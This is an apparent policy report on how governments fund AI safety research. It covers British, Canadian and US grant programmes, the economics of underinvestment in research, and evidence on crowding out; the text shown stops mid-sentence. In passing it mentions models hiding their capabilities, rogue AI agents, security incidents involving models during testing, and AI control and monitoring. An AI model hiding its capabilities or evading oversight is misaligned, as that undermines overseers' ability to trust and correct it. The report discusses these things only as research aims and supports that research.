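# Government Grants for AI Safety Research: Choosing High-Upside Projects and Avoiding Waste, Capture and Chilled Dissent

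## What governments fund when they fund AI safety research

AI safety research is meant to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm, whether by accident, through misuse, or because a system acts against its operators' intentions. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, do much of this work. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They leave some of it undone because much of the benefit would go to people who don't pay for it. In recent years, governments have begun to fund some of the remaining work through grants to universities, non-profits and small companies, and through public institutes that study AI models directly.

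### What the research consists of

The field has no agreed boundary, but most public programmes pay for some mix of alignment, interpretability, robustness testing and work on society's resilience.

Alignment research asks how to make AI systems act as people intend. Developers often correct a model that misbehaves by training it further, and nobody knows how far to trust the correction. Linglong Kong, a statistician at the University of Alberta, has a Canadian grant to find out when such retraining can serve as a safety mechanism and when a system needs something more fundamental, according to Brooks (2026), in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*. (CIFAR is the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, a charity that distributes government research money.)

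Interpretability is the attempt to understand why a model produces the output it does. The AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* lists LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, among the British government's grantees. LawZero is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and a second checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that a person can follow the reasoning. Many interpretability researchers instead try to understand the internal workings of existing models.

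Robustness testing looks for the conditions under which a system fails, including when someone is trying to make it fail. Rare failures are hard to find. If a model gives out dangerous instructions once in a million requests, a tester who sends it 10,000 requests has a 99% chance of seeing nothing wrong, and a clean run of that size rules out only failure rates above roughly 3 in 10,000 (at 95% confidence). If the same model answered a hundred million requests a day, it would fail about a hundred times daily. Bei Jiang, also at Alberta, has a grant to apply the statistics of rare events to this problem, and Brooks reports that evaluators of language models seldom use those tools.

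Researchers who work on resilience accept that AI systems are imperfect and study how hospitals, courts or power grids can withstand their failures. Carl Macrae of the University of Nottingham, for example, is designing processes for investigating AI incidents and learning from them. His project is one of 20 in the AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI Resilience*, which covers a wide range of work. The others include risk training for union workers, a study of AI in judicial decisions, and a project called "Artificial intelligence Enabled Guide for Investment Strategies", whose title doesn't make clear how it relates to serious harm.

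### Five ways for a state to pay

A grant pays researchers to carry out an agreed plan, and they keep the money whether or not the idea works. With a contract, the state describes a problem and pays a supplier to solve it. Britain has such a scheme for AI start-ups, which covers problems from hospital waiting lists to cyber security, according to the UK government's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services*. A prize pays only after somebody has succeeded. The British Budget of October 2026 includes a £15 million prize, but its first award is aimed at health problems, not safety, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

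Computing time matters more in AI than in most sciences, because experiments on large models cost more than a university department can usually afford. A funder can provide it directly, as the UK government does through *The Alignment Project*, with cloud capacity from Amazon Web Services. Lastly, a government can hire researchers itself. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models and conducts research, has recruited more than 100 technical staff.

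The state bears most of the risk of failure under a grant, whereas competitors bear it under a prize, and those without savings or investors may never enter. This is a strong reason to use grants for research that will probably fail but could be very valuable. It is also why how officials choose and supervise grants matters so much.

### The life of one grant

The Alignment Project, which the AI Security Institute (AISI) runs with a coalition of public bodies, companies and charities, is easy to examine because its rules are public. AISI set the priority research areas and opened the call on 30 July 2025 to universities, start-ups, non-profits and independent teams worldwide. According to AISI's *How to apply*, applicants had until 10 September to send an expression of interest, a short first version of the proposal. AISI checked eligibility, carried out due diligence, and judged each submission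 on five points: relevance, feasibility, novelty, practical use, and whether the team and budget could deliver. It planned to return results within a week.

Shortlisted applicants then spent four weeks improving their plans with a "Research Sponsor", an expert assigned by AISI. A separate panel, rather than the sponsor, scored the full application. Each funder in the coalition could also score it by its own criteria before the funders agreed on what to fund, so an application could do well with AISI's panel and still not interest a particular partner. AISI scheduled decisions for November 2025, and ministers announced the first 60 awards, from more than 800 applications, in February 2026.

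Successful applicants to AISI sign a standard funding agreement, which AISI does not negotiate, though other funders in the coalition may use different terms. Work starts within two weeks. AISI pays monthly in arrears, after receiving reports against agreed milestones, so grantees must cover their costs first. This may be harder for a two-person non-profit than for a large university, and AISI will consider a single advance payment in exceptional circumstances. The sponsor and the project team hold check-in meetings as often as the project requires. At the end, the grantee submits an evaluation report, which AISI compares with the agreed outcomes.

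Renewal is where practice is thinnest. AISI's published steps end with the final report, and a team that wants to continue has to look for another call. CIFAR does it differently for the four Canadian projects in the same coalition. It gives each $165,000 for one year and leaves open an extension for a second. (Four first-year awards come to $660,000, so CIFAR's headline figure of $1 million must cover something more, perhaps the computing resources or part of a second year.)

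Other programmes divide the power to choose projects differently. For its resilience grants, AISI left the evaluation to two parts of UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the country's main public research funder. More than 150 outside reviewers cut over 300 applications to 82, an expert panel assessed those, and AISI chose the final 20. In the United States, DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for ambitious research, and the National Science Foundation (NSF) are setting up AI Forge. NSF says a forum of industry, university and government participants will identify, fund and manage university-led projects, with a nonprofit as administrator.

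### The main programmes in late 2026

Announcements often fail to distinguish institutes' budgets from money for outside researchers. In its plan for the years to 2030, Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2025) gave AISI £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million a year after that to fund the whole institute. The grants are smaller. The Alignment Project began with £15 million and grew to £27 million with partners' contributions. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* reports £5 million for a second AISI scheme, which funds work on misuse and the security of AI systems. The resilience grants, at up to £200,000 for each of 20 projects, cannot have cost more than £4 million.

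The three schemes total about £36 million, some of it from companies and charities. AISI's budget for 2025/26 and 2026/27 combined is £126 million. The two figures should not be added, because AISI presumably pays its share of the grants from that budget.

DARPA expects its AI Forge programme to make several awards a year, each lasting up to a year and worth between $750,000 and $3 million or more. It gives no total budget, but five awards would cost between $3.75 million and $15 million or more. The programme covers interpretability, robustness against attack, and AI control (keeping a system within limits even if it is misaligned). The US government's AI testing centre, called CAISI until it was renamed CAISSI in 2026, collaborates on it. DARPA's *AI Forge* reports that the agency received nearly 130 responses when it asked universities what they could offer.

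| Programme and funder | Form | Amount | Dates and status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Money for outside researchers** | | | | |
| Alignment Project (AISI and partners) | Grants, computing time | Over £27m; £50,000 to £1m per project | Opened July 2025; 60 awards February 2026; now closed | AI Security Institute |
| Challenge Fund (AISI) | Grants | £5m; up to £200,000 per project | Opened March 2025 | Government Technology |
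| Systemic Safety Grants (AISI with UKRI) | Grants | At most £4m; up to £200,000 for each of 20 projects | Awarded 2025; closed | AI Security Institute |
| AI and cyber security challenge fund (UK) | Competition for UK innovators | £25m | Announced October 2026 | HM Treasury |
| Canadian projects in the Alignment Project (CIFAR) | Grants, computing time | C$1m; C$165,000 a year for each of four | Awarded February 2026; second year possible | Brooks |
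| AI Forge (DARPA and NSF, with CAISSI) | University-led projects | $750,000 to $3m or more each; no total | In preparation in 2026 | DARPA |
| **Institutes and agencies** | | | | |
| AISI, planned budget | In-house work and grants | £66m in 2025/26, then £60m a year to 2029/30 | Plan of October 2025 | DSIT |
| AISI, additional money | Testing, research, standards | £120m | October 2026 Budget; no end date given | HM Treasury |
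| AI Biosecurity Lab (UK) | New public laboratory | £100m, plus up to £200m in model credits from companies | October 2026 Budget | HM Treasury |
| Advanced Research and Invention Agency, ARIA (UK) | Whole agency, all fields | £220m in 2026/27 | Safety share not separated | DSIT |

The largest grant programme in the table, shown in the first row, has so far run only one round. In the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, published in February 2026, ministers promised a second round for that summer. By August, the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* listed applications as closed and a similar programme as "unlikely" in 2026, though AISI still expected to run other academic grant schemes.

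The table leaves out several larger sums. UKRI has committed £1.6 billion to AI for 2026 to 2030, and its priorities include explainable AI, which overlaps with interpretability, but it gives no figure for safety. Kovac (2026) reported in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* that the White House made this pledge in July 2026, but the money is for using AI in science. The European Union's research programme, Horizon Europe, funds AI work along with many other subjects. Britain plans to contribute £2.1 billion in 2026/27 to EU programmes including Horizon, but DSIT's plan gives no separate figure for AI safety. Australia's AI Safety Institute belongs to the Alignment Project's coalition, but the published total does not show its share.

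### The October 2026 Budget

The £120 million for AISI is the largest new sum in the table that is clearly for AI safety. The government outlined it a few days before the Budget of 28 October. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had been involved in security incidents during testing, and that on 22 October governments and companies had shut down websites after AI models found critical flaws in the programming language PHP. The plan a year earlier was to hold AISI at £60 million a year, which DSIT described as enough to maintain current operations.

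HM Treasury did not say over how many years AISI will spend the money, so it is unclear how big an increase this is. If AISI spends all of it in the four financial years to March 2030, its planned total rises from £240 million to £360 million, an average of £90 million a year. HM Treasury said the money was for testing, research and technical standards, but not how much would go to outside grants. University researchers therefore cannot tell much from the announcement about whether to expect a new call for proposals.

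That sum is part of a larger security package, which also includes £165 million for biosecurity (£100 million for the laboratory and £65 million for surveillance and medical countermeasures), £60 million for a National Cyber Shield, and £70 million for a centre that will use AI to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure. The package totals £415 million, including AISI's money, according to *Budget Bytes* (2026) from techUK, a trade body that had asked for more AISI funding. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) adds £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate incidents involving rogue AI agents.

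Not all of this is AI safety research. The biosecurity laboratory will use AI to spot biological threats, which makes society more resilient but will not make any AI system behave better. Much of the cyber money is for defensive tools and the people who run them. Even the Cyber Shield's £25 million challenge fund is for British AI and cyber security innovators, so it may buy products as much as research.

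### Beside companies and charities

Public funders now operate on a similar scale to charities. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Open Philanthropy, the largest charitable funder in the area, paid for about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024. The UK's Alignment Project opened with £15 million (around $20 million), more than Open Philanthropy's estimated spending on such projects that year. The estimate is Transformer's own count and leaves out other kinds of safety work, and Open Philanthropy is Transformer's main funder. More recent charitable calls have been of comparable size. For example, the Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* offered around $10 million in autumn 2026 for work on what countries other than the US and China can do. Public and charitable funding also partly overlap, because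 charities such as Schmidt Sciences belong to the Alignment Project's coalition.

Company spending is much harder to measure, and the visible part is what developers give away. OpenAI put £5.6 million into the Alignment Project, about a fifth of the total, and said the money would not influence which projects won (Business Today, *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*). Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers researchers up to $50,000 each in credits for the company's own training service. The £200 million in model credits for the biosecurity laboratory is a maximum, and a credit's face value reflects what the company charges, not what the computing costs it to supply.

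Public grants probably make up a small part of all AI safety research, but any percentage is a guess because there is no reliable figure for what developers spend on safety internally. Their accounts do not usually show this spending separately, and it may not be separable, because training a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests is both safety work and product development.

Even small sums can cause problems that are well documented in other fields of research funding. Waste occurs when money and researchers' time go into losing applications, delays and interrupted projects. Regulatory capture occurs when a public body comes to serve the industry it oversees. In AI, this could mean companies steering the research that ought to test their products. A chilling effect occurs when researchers withhold lawful findings or criticism for fear of losing their funding or position.

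## Why companies underfund some safety research

A company that pays for research usually gets only part of its value, because competitors learn from the results and the public may benefit without buying anything. Economists argued around 1960 that companies therefore underfund research, and most of the case for public research money still rests on this argument. It applies strongly to some AI safety research and hardly at all to the rest.

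### Costly to make, cheap to copy

The argument came from two American economists with ties to the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Richard Nelson published "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research" in 1959, and Kenneth Arrow followed in 1962.

Basic research often turns out to be useful in fields nobody expected, so a company that sells in one or two markets can profit from only a few of its uses. The company could try to capture more of the benefit by keeping the results to itself, but science advances fastest when everybody can build on them. In *Reflections on “The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research”*, Nelson (2006) recalled that he had preferred universities and public laboratories for basic research because they were more likely than companies to make their findings fully public.

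Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) treats research as the production of information, which is hard to sell. A buyer can copy it for almost nothing and then compete with the seller. Buyers also can't judge what information is worth until they have seen it, and by then they have no reason to pay. Patents solve only part of this problem. Arrow imagined someone discovering that a certain metal resists heat. The discoverer could perhaps charge everyone who uses the metal for that purpose. But an inventor who hears the news and tests related metals has also used the discovery, and no patent system could trace and charge for every use of that kind.

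Research is also risky, and companies can't easily insure themselves against failure, because a researcher who gets paid whether or not a project succeeds has less reason to make it succeed. A large company can spread the risk by running many small projects, though Arrow considered this an imperfect solution.

Finally, information costs the same to produce however many people use it. A test for hidden flaws in AI models costs the same to develop whether one company uses it or fifty do. Society does best if the developer gives the finished test away, but a developer who expects to do that has little reason to create it. If the developer charges for the test or keeps it secret, fewer models get tested.

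Arrow expected the shortfall to be worst in basic research, because other researchers are its only direct users. He also suspected a bias against major inventions. An inventor who slightly reduces an industry's costs can charge the industry everything it saves, but a drastic reduction also lowers prices, so consumers get a share of the benefit that the inventor can't collect.

Arrow concluded that governments, or other bodies that don't need to make a profit, would have to pay for some research. He did not assume they would do it well, and he left open how much they should spend and how to spend it efficiently. By 2006, Nelson thought that he and Arrow had relied too heavily on the idea of market failure. Showing that companies do something badly doesn't show that a university or a government will do it better. Finding that out requires studying how those institutions work.

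### When a company turns down a worthwhile project

Suppose a project costs c. It brings a benefit p to the company that pays for it and a spillover s to everybody else. The company will skip the project even though it is worthwhile when

p < c < p + s

The company would lose money because p is less than c, but society as a whole would gain because the total benefit, p + s, is greater than c.

For example, a developer could spend £10 million on a method for detecting when a model is hiding what it can do. The method would be worth £4 million to the developer, £16 million to its rivals and £30 million to the public. The total benefit would be £50 million, so society would gain £40 million after costs. But the developer would lose £6 million, so it would spend the money on something else.

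A grant of £6 million would let the developer break even, and slightly more would give it a reason to go ahead. The public would get something worth £30 million to it for about £6 million, without the government covering the whole cost. But officials don't know p. A developer that expects to gain £12 million would do the project anyway, but it has an incentive to tell a funder that it expects only £4 million. The grant would then replace money the company would have spent.

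Companies could sometimes solve the problem themselves. If the £16 million were spread evenly over four rivals, five companies would each gain £4 million. If they shared the cost, they would pay £2 million each and all come out ahead. But each would gain more by letting the other four pay. The project would survive if two companies stayed out, since the remaining three would pay about £3.3 million each. If a third left, the last two would have to pay £5 million each for something worth £4 million to each of them, and the deal would fail.

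All these figures are expected values. If the project had a one in ten chance of working, it would have to be worth £40 million to the developer on success to have an expected value of £4 million now. A company with many projects can accept those odds, but a small one may not survive nine failures, so it will demand a better return before it tries.

The spillover can also be negative. Some research mainly helps one company take customers from another, and the rival's loss must be subtracted from s. If that loss is large enough, companies may do too much of this research. Economists therefore had to measure the gap.

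### What economists have measured

Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, separately estimated how much firms gain from the knowledge produced by each other's research and how much they lose when that research draws away their customers. The gains were much larger. Across the US firms they studied, the return to society from research and development (R&D) was at least twice the return to the firm that paid for it. To check that the research caused the benefits, they used changes in federal and state tax incentives, which lead firms to spend more or less for reasons largely unrelated to how promising their technology is.

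In *Have R&D Spillovers Changed?*, Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2018) repeated the exercise for 1,985 firms with data up to 2015. They first measured how similar each pair of firms' technology was by comparing how their patents were spread over 426 classes. Scores range from 0 for no overlap to 1 for the same mix. If one firm patents in a single class and the other splits its patents evenly between that class and another, the pair scores about 0.7.

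For each firm, they then added up the R&D of all the others, giving more weight to those with similar technology. This total represents the knowledge the firm might pick up from them. They calculated a second total that gave more weight to firms with sales in the same industries, which measures how much R&D the firm's direct competitors do. They then estimated what happened to firms as each total grew.

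Firms tended to have higher productivity and market value when firms with similar technology did more research, and lower market value when their competitors did more. From these two effects, Lucking and colleagues estimated that additional R&D returned 57.7% to society and 13.6% to the firm doing it. The social return was about four times the private one, up from about three times in the earlier period.

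Using tax changes to isolate the causal effect cut the estimated benefit of neighbours' research to a firm's market value by two-thirds, so that estimate calls for caution. Booms across a whole branch of technology probably explain part of the simple correlation, since they raise share prices and research budgets together. The estimated effect on productivity held up better.

In 2020, Benjamin Jones and Lawrence Summers compared economy-wide growth with total spending on innovation, which let them estimate the social return without tracing who learned what from whom. They also concluded that the return is very large. But their estimate is an average over all innovation, and a funder wants to know the return on the next project.

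None of these estimates is about AI safety. The firm-level studies cover companies that hold patents, but many safety results appear as papers or free software. The studies also measure benefits mainly through the sales and value of other firms, and a prevented accident does not show up in sales. AI developers are also unusual in how much their methods and customers overlap, so one would expect them to learn a lot from each other's research and to lose a lot from each other's success. Research in general has a large gap between private and social returns, but these estimates do not justify multiplying the value of a safety project by four.

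### Sorting safety research by who gains

Nelson and Arrow both thought the problem was worst in basic research, but safety research doesn't divide neatly into basic and applied, so it is more useful to ask who gains from the results. As Nelson later pointed out, most modern science, including most university science, belongs to fields concerned with practical problems. His favourite case was the transistor. William Shockley's team at Bell Laboratories built a device that worked, though not in the way they had predicted, and the puzzle led Shockley to new theory and a Nobel Prize. An AI company that notices odd behaviour in its chatbot may end up doing fundamental research for similar reasons.

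**Work that makes a product reliable** mostly pays for itself. Customers prefer a model that follows instructions, doesn't invent facts and doesn't leak their data, so the work increases sales. The developer's private benefit (p) is therefore greater than its cost (c). Rivals may copy the method and the public may benefit too, but the developer would have done the work without those wider benefits.

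**Theory for future systems** is much harder to justify to shareholders. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether people could still check the work of a system far more capable than they are. The researcher may never find an answer, and an answer may not affect any product for years. By then, the researcher will probably have published the idea or moved to another company, and competitors will be able to use it as freely as the company that funded it.

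Negative results are valuable mainly to other people. A team that spends six months learning that a monitoring method doesn't work has already benefited, because it can stop. Writing up the failure would save competitors six months each, but it takes time and may embarrass the company. The company therefore gains little or nothing from publishing, or even loses, when the benefit to others is largest.

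**Tools that help rivals**, such as shared tests or incident databases, have the cost structure Arrow described, in which one developer pays and everybody can use the result. A company may still release a test if it wants that test to become the industry standard, but then it has a reason to choose one on which its own models do well.

**Findings that argue for delay** can make p negative. Suppose a study costs £1 million and has an even chance of uncovering a flaw that would postpone a release, costing the developer £20 million. The developer's expected benefit is minus £10 million, so it would need a grant of £11 million to break even. An outside researcher with no product to release would need only £1 million. This is a good reason to fund independent teams for such work, even if the company's own staff know more about the model.

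The example assumes that the developer could have gone ahead without the flaw costing it anything. If customers would have found the flaw within a week and demanded refunds, the developer would want to know about it in advance. Companies have the weakest incentive to look for flaws that harm other people, appear late, or are hard to trace to a particular model.

The US government used a version of this reasoning to justify its AI Forge programme. In the programme's research agenda, DARPA says that the challenges it covers "lack immediate commercial payoff" and that private industry therefore underfunds and under-explores them. DARPA drew these challenges from several sources, including a January 2026 workshop attended by eight leading AI companies and officials from more than fifteen defence and intelligence agencies. The companies agreed on the challenges, which suggests they at least consider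 the problems real.

Some of the 15 challenges fit DARPA's description. One is to find the cause of a failure that emerges only after a long series of interactions, without access to the inside of the model. This would help an investigator or a customer more than the developer, who already has that access. Another is to evaluate scientific work by AI systems whose expertise exceeds that of the people checking it. Others look more commercial. DARPA wants better "sandboxes", which restrict what an AI agent can do and what information it can reach. Any bank that uses agents would pay for a good one. It would also pay for records of which parts of a system were written by people and which by other AI systems.

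DARPA does not publish figures for what companies already spend on each challenge, so its claim is a judgement, made while it was arguing for its own programme. It may still be right about the early stages of research. The agency says it wants to reduce the risk enough for companies to invest later, which is close to Arrow's point that businesses avoid research with very uncertain results. For example, a bank that would buy a proven sandbox won't fund five years of research that may not produce one.

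Universities have less reason than companies to avoid awkward questions, but they often lack the resources to answer them. Chesterman and Loy (2026) argue in *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that AI research has moved decisively to private laboratories with better access to data, computing power and engineers, and that universities find it increasingly hard to examine or reproduce what those laboratories build. In the formula, c is therefore higher outside the company. Matthew Marge, DARPA's programme manager for AI Forge, says some research is difficult to do without both the scale of a frontier company and the depth of a university. A grant that pays salaries but provides no access to large models may fund the wrong research.

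### A model of the AI supply chain

Developers can underinvest in safety even when all the benefits go to paying customers. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) shows how this can happen, using a mathematical model in which one provider sells AI access to several competing businesses. For example, the businesses could be travel agencies that use a chatbot to answer customers. If the chatbot gives somebody wrong legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers, but Tsoy assumes that the provider's does not.

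Events happen in this order:

1. The provider decides how much safety training to do.
2. It negotiates an access fee with each agency.
3. Each agency decides how much safety training to add for its own use.
4. The agencies decide how much to sell, and compete for customers.

Tsoy works backwards from the last step, because each participant takes account of what the others will do next. An agency's cost for each sale is

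a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β

Here a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, and b measures how expensive accidents are. The agency collects k pieces of safety data and the provider collects n. The exponent β measures how quickly accidents fall as training increases. The exponent ρ is between 0 and 1 because the provider's general data is less useful to a travel agency than travel data.

Each agency has a target level of protection and makes up whatever the provider leaves undone. If the target is 100 and the provider supplies 30, each agency adds 70. If the provider supplies 40, each agency adds 60. With ten agencies, the provider's 10 extra units save them 100 units of work in total.

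The provider has to bargain with each agency over fees, so the agencies keep part of the savings from any extra work and the provider stops too early. It would do the extra work if its fees captured all of the savings. Suppose the provider charges a flat subscription, its bargaining power gives it half of any gain, and ρ is 0.5. In Tsoy's formulas, as long as the agencies are still adding training of their own, the provider then collects only about a quarter of the data that would maximise the industry's combined profit. The agencies would be better off if they jointly paid for more, but each negotiates alone.

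This doesn't necessarily make the chatbots less safe. As long as the agencies add safety work of their own, they cover the whole shortfall, but this is inefficient because ten businesses each do work that the provider could have done once. The provider affects the final level of safety only if it does so much that the agencies stop doing any themselves. Tsoy therefore concludes only that the provider may underinvest.

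Competition among the agencies, by contrast, gives each one more reason to invest than the industry as a whole has, because an agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take customers from its rivals. With ten agencies, β equal to 1 and services that are fairly close substitutes (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), each agency's target is twice the level that would maximise their combined profit. But competition also reduces profits, and Tsoy finds that adding agencies lowers the target.

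In this model, the best recipient of a safety subsidy depends on whether the agencies are still doing their own training. If they are, subsidising them raises the final level of protection, while subsidising the provider only reduces duplication. Once they have stopped, the subsidy should go to the provider, because subsidising the agencies no longer raises protection. Fines for accidents encourage investment in both cases and need no public money, but they also reduce profits and may slow the adoption of AI. Moving some of the agencies' existing liability to the provider changes only the fee, because the provider passes the cost back to them.

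Tsoy deals with everyday errors and explicitly leaves out catastrophic risks. The model also covers spending on safety training rather than research, so competing developers have no findings to copy. Copying would probably make underinvestment worse, as would serious harm to people who are customers of neither the provider nor the agencies. Tsoy considers harm to consumers in an appendix and finds that safer products can lead to more accidents in total, because they are cheaper to supply and businesses sell more of them.

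### What racing adds

Nobody in Tsoy's model gains by releasing a product early. In an extension with several providers, where customers cannot switch easily, fees fall but investment in safety stays the same. Frontier developers, however, could gain by releasing early if a customer who signs with the first company to release a new model may stay for years.

A safety project that costs £10 million and is worth £13 million to the developer in better sales would normally go ahead. But if it also delays the release by two months, and rivals use the time to win customers worth £5 million, the benefit falls to £8 million, below its cost, and the developer drops the project. If all the developers delayed by two months, none would lose customers to the others and each would want to do the work, but no developer can bring that about by itself.

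Racing can therefore stop companies from doing even research that usually pays for itself. It also makes grants to companies more expensive. In the earlier example, a developer that gained £4 million from a £10 million project needed a £6 million grant. If the project also cost it £5 million in lost customers, it would need £11 million, which is more than the research itself costs.

Funding outside teams avoids this problem at the research stage, since they have no release to delay, but it returns when a company decides whether to use their findings. For example, DARPA's agenda includes finding methods that check only an AI agent's most dangerous actions in advance, because checking every action would be safer but can cause prohibitive delays at scale. A grant can pay for work on a faster check, but it can't make a developer accept a slower product while competitors sell a quicker one.

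How much safety research companies actually drop for this reason is hard to establish, because they seldom announce what they decided not to do.

### Why companies do more than the theory predicts

Developers have published a great deal of safety research, although a simple reading of Arrow implies that they would publish almost none. In 2022 OpenAI described how it used human ratings to train models to follow instructions, and Anthropic described how it trained a model to criticise its own answers according to written principles. Competitors could use both ideas. Developers also donate money, as OpenAI did to the UK's Alignment Project.

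Those two papers are weaker evidence against the theory than they seem, because both methods also made chatbots better products. A company can profit from such work even if others copy it six months later. But publishing research with less commercial value may also benefit a company by helping it attract researchers who care about safety or want to be known for their work.

Companies also need to do their own research to understand other people's, an idea from Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal that Philippe Aghion and Xavier Jaravel (2015) discuss. A developer with no interpretability team will struggle to use an interpretability method that a rival publishes. Spillovers can therefore lead companies to do more research, whereas Nelson and Arrow expected them to do less. Lucking and colleagues' data are consistent with this: when R&D by firms with similar technology was 10% higher, a firm's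 own R&D was about 12.5% higher relative to its sales. The social return in the same data was still four times the private return, so the effect narrows the gap between them but doesn't close it.

A developer that has had to explain a security failure like those of 2026 to customers and regulators will value prevention more highly than before. The prospect of paying damages also encourages prevention. Both incentives weaken for the largest harms, though, because a company can't lose more than it owns. Suppose a developer worth £50 billion faces a 1% chance of causing £1 trillion of damage. The expected loss to society is £10 billion, but the developer can lose at most £50 billion, so its own expected loss is £500 million. Spending £2 billion to remove the risk would benefit society but leave the developer's shareholders worse off.

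An industry fund may be the best private substitute for a grant, because AI developers share a reputation. If an accident at one company makes people distrust all AI products, every developer benefits when its rivals are careful. They are then in a similar position to the five companies that would each gain £4 million from a £10 million project, and a fund could make sense for all of them. There are also few frontier developers, so they can see who isn't paying. The fund would still reflect the industry's interests. The five companies together gain £20 million of the project's £50 million benefit to society, so they would pay for it at £10 million but not at £25 million, although it would still be worth twice its cost to society. They would be even less likely to pay for a study that might persuade governments to delay all of their products at once.

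## When a public grant adds research and when it replaces it

Companies leave some worthwhile safety research undone, but a grant helps only if it pays for research that nobody else would have funded. Economists call this extra research the grant's additionality. If a company or charity would have funded the work anyway, the grant crowds out that money. The AI safety programmes are too new for us to know how often this happens, so the best evidence comes from other fields.

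### What a pound adds

Suppose that a share q of the work in a grant programme would have gone ahead without it. Then

added research = (1 − q) × money spent

Let q be the share of a programme's research that would have been funded without it. If q is 0.2, a £10 million programme adds £8 million of research, and each added pound costs taxpayers £1.25. If q is 0.75, the same programme adds only £2.5 million, and each added pound costs £4. The second programme may well look better from outside, because researchers who could have found money elsewhere tend to produce good papers whoever funds them.

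A funder that picks the best proposals can therefore achieve less than one that also considers who else might fund them. Imagine that a famous team and an unknown team each ask for £1 million. The famous team's project would be worth £10 million, but there is a 90% chance that somebody else will fund it. The unknown team's project would be worth £4 million, with a 20% chance of another backer. Funding the unknown team adds £3.2 million of expected benefit, compared with £1 million for the famous team.

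The formula assumes that displaced money leaves the field, and often it doesn't. A charity that was about to fund a project still has its money when the government steps in, and may spend it on another safety project. If r is the share of displaced money that returns to safety research, then

added research = (1 − q + qr) × money spent

How much a grant adds depends heavily on whose money it replaces. With q at 0.75 and r at 0.8, the £10 million programme adds £8.5 million. If the grant replaces money from a company that would spend the savings on its next product, r is close to zero and the programme again adds about £2.5 million.

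Public money can also attract private money. If a small grant shows that an idea works, an investor may pay for the next stage, so that each pound of public money adds more than a pound of research spending.

### Older studies disagree

*Is Public R&D a Complement or Substitute for Private R&D?* (David, Hall and Toole, 1999) reviewed 35 years of studies of whether public money mostly adds to private research spending or replaces it. Eleven of the 33 results suggested replacement. These included nine of the 19 results for individual companies or parts of companies, but only two of the 14 for whole industries and economies. Replacement was also more common in American data (nine of 21) than elsewhere (two of 12).

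The paper rightly warns against treating this count as conclusive. Few of the studies could determine what companies would have done without the money. Governments and companies both spend more on a technology when it looks promising, so their budgets can rise together even if neither affects the other. The studies of whole economies are especially prone to this problem.

The estimates also vary widely in size. One industry-level study estimated that each public dollar added between seven and 74 cents of private spending. Another surveyed research executives at 25 companies about energy technology. An extra federal dollar led these companies to spend six cents more of their own money over two years, but when they lost a federal dollar, they cut their own spending by 44 cents over three years instead of making up the loss.

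Most of this evidence concerns government contracts with companies, many of them for American defence, so it is a poor guide to the effects of university grants. A study of the US drug industry is more relevant because it covered public research done outside companies. When the stock of publicly funded basic research was 10% larger, drug companies spent about 5% more on their own research. That increase took six to eight years, much longer than an AI safety funder would hope.

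### When the money goes into pay

Even a grant that raises total spending may buy less research than it seems to. Most research money pays salaries, and scientists take years to train. If a government suddenly wants more research, it must bid for people who already have jobs, which raises their pay.

In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, Goolsbee (1998) used US wage data and found that federal research spending significantly raised scientists' pay, especially in defence-related fields such as physics and aeronautical engineering. Goolsbee therefore concluded that the usual estimates of how well research subsidies work may be 30 to 50% too high.

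Even a modest pay rise can greatly reduce the amount of research a grant adds. Suppose a field spends £100 million a year, all on salaries, and the government adds £10 million. If everyone's pay rises by 3%, the £110 million buys what £106.8 million would have bought before. The government has added £6.8 million of research, so counting the full £10 million overstates the effect by 47%. Most of the pay rise goes to people who have no government grant. Their employers must pay more for the same work, and some will respond by doing less of it. A study of grant winners would not detect this form of crowding out.

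### Narrow winners and narrow losers

More recent studies give better estimates of what would have happened without the grant. *Financing Innovation* (Howell, 2017) uses records of the US Department of Energy's grants to small companies. Officials rank the applicants in each competition before they know how many awards the budget will allow. A typical competition has 11 applicants and one or two winners, so a company ranked second may win in one competition and lose in another for reasons unrelated to its quality. Comparing companies just above and just below the cutoff is therefore close to an experiment.

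Companies in the programme first compete for up to $150,000 to show that an idea can work, and the winners may then apply for up to $1 million. *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy* (Howell, 2019) covered more than 4,500 companies that applied between 1995 and 2013. The first-stage grant increased a company's later patents, weighted by citations from other patents, by about 250%. It also raised employment by about 19% and revenue by 15%.

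*Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (Howell, 2014), an early version of the research, found that an award raised a company's chance of later getting venture capital from 10% to 19%. This is the clearest evidence against crowding out, because if the grants had merely replaced private investment, one would expect winners to raise less of it.

The $1 million grant achieved much less per dollar. It doubled citation-weighted patents, but this estimate comes from a simple comparison of winners and losers, which probably overstates the effect. Howell found no clear effect on jobs or revenue. In *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, an article for the US National Bureau of Economic Research, she attributes the weak results partly to who applied. Almost 40% of the companies that had won the small grant never applied for the large one, and a disproportionate number of those had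 already raised venture capital.

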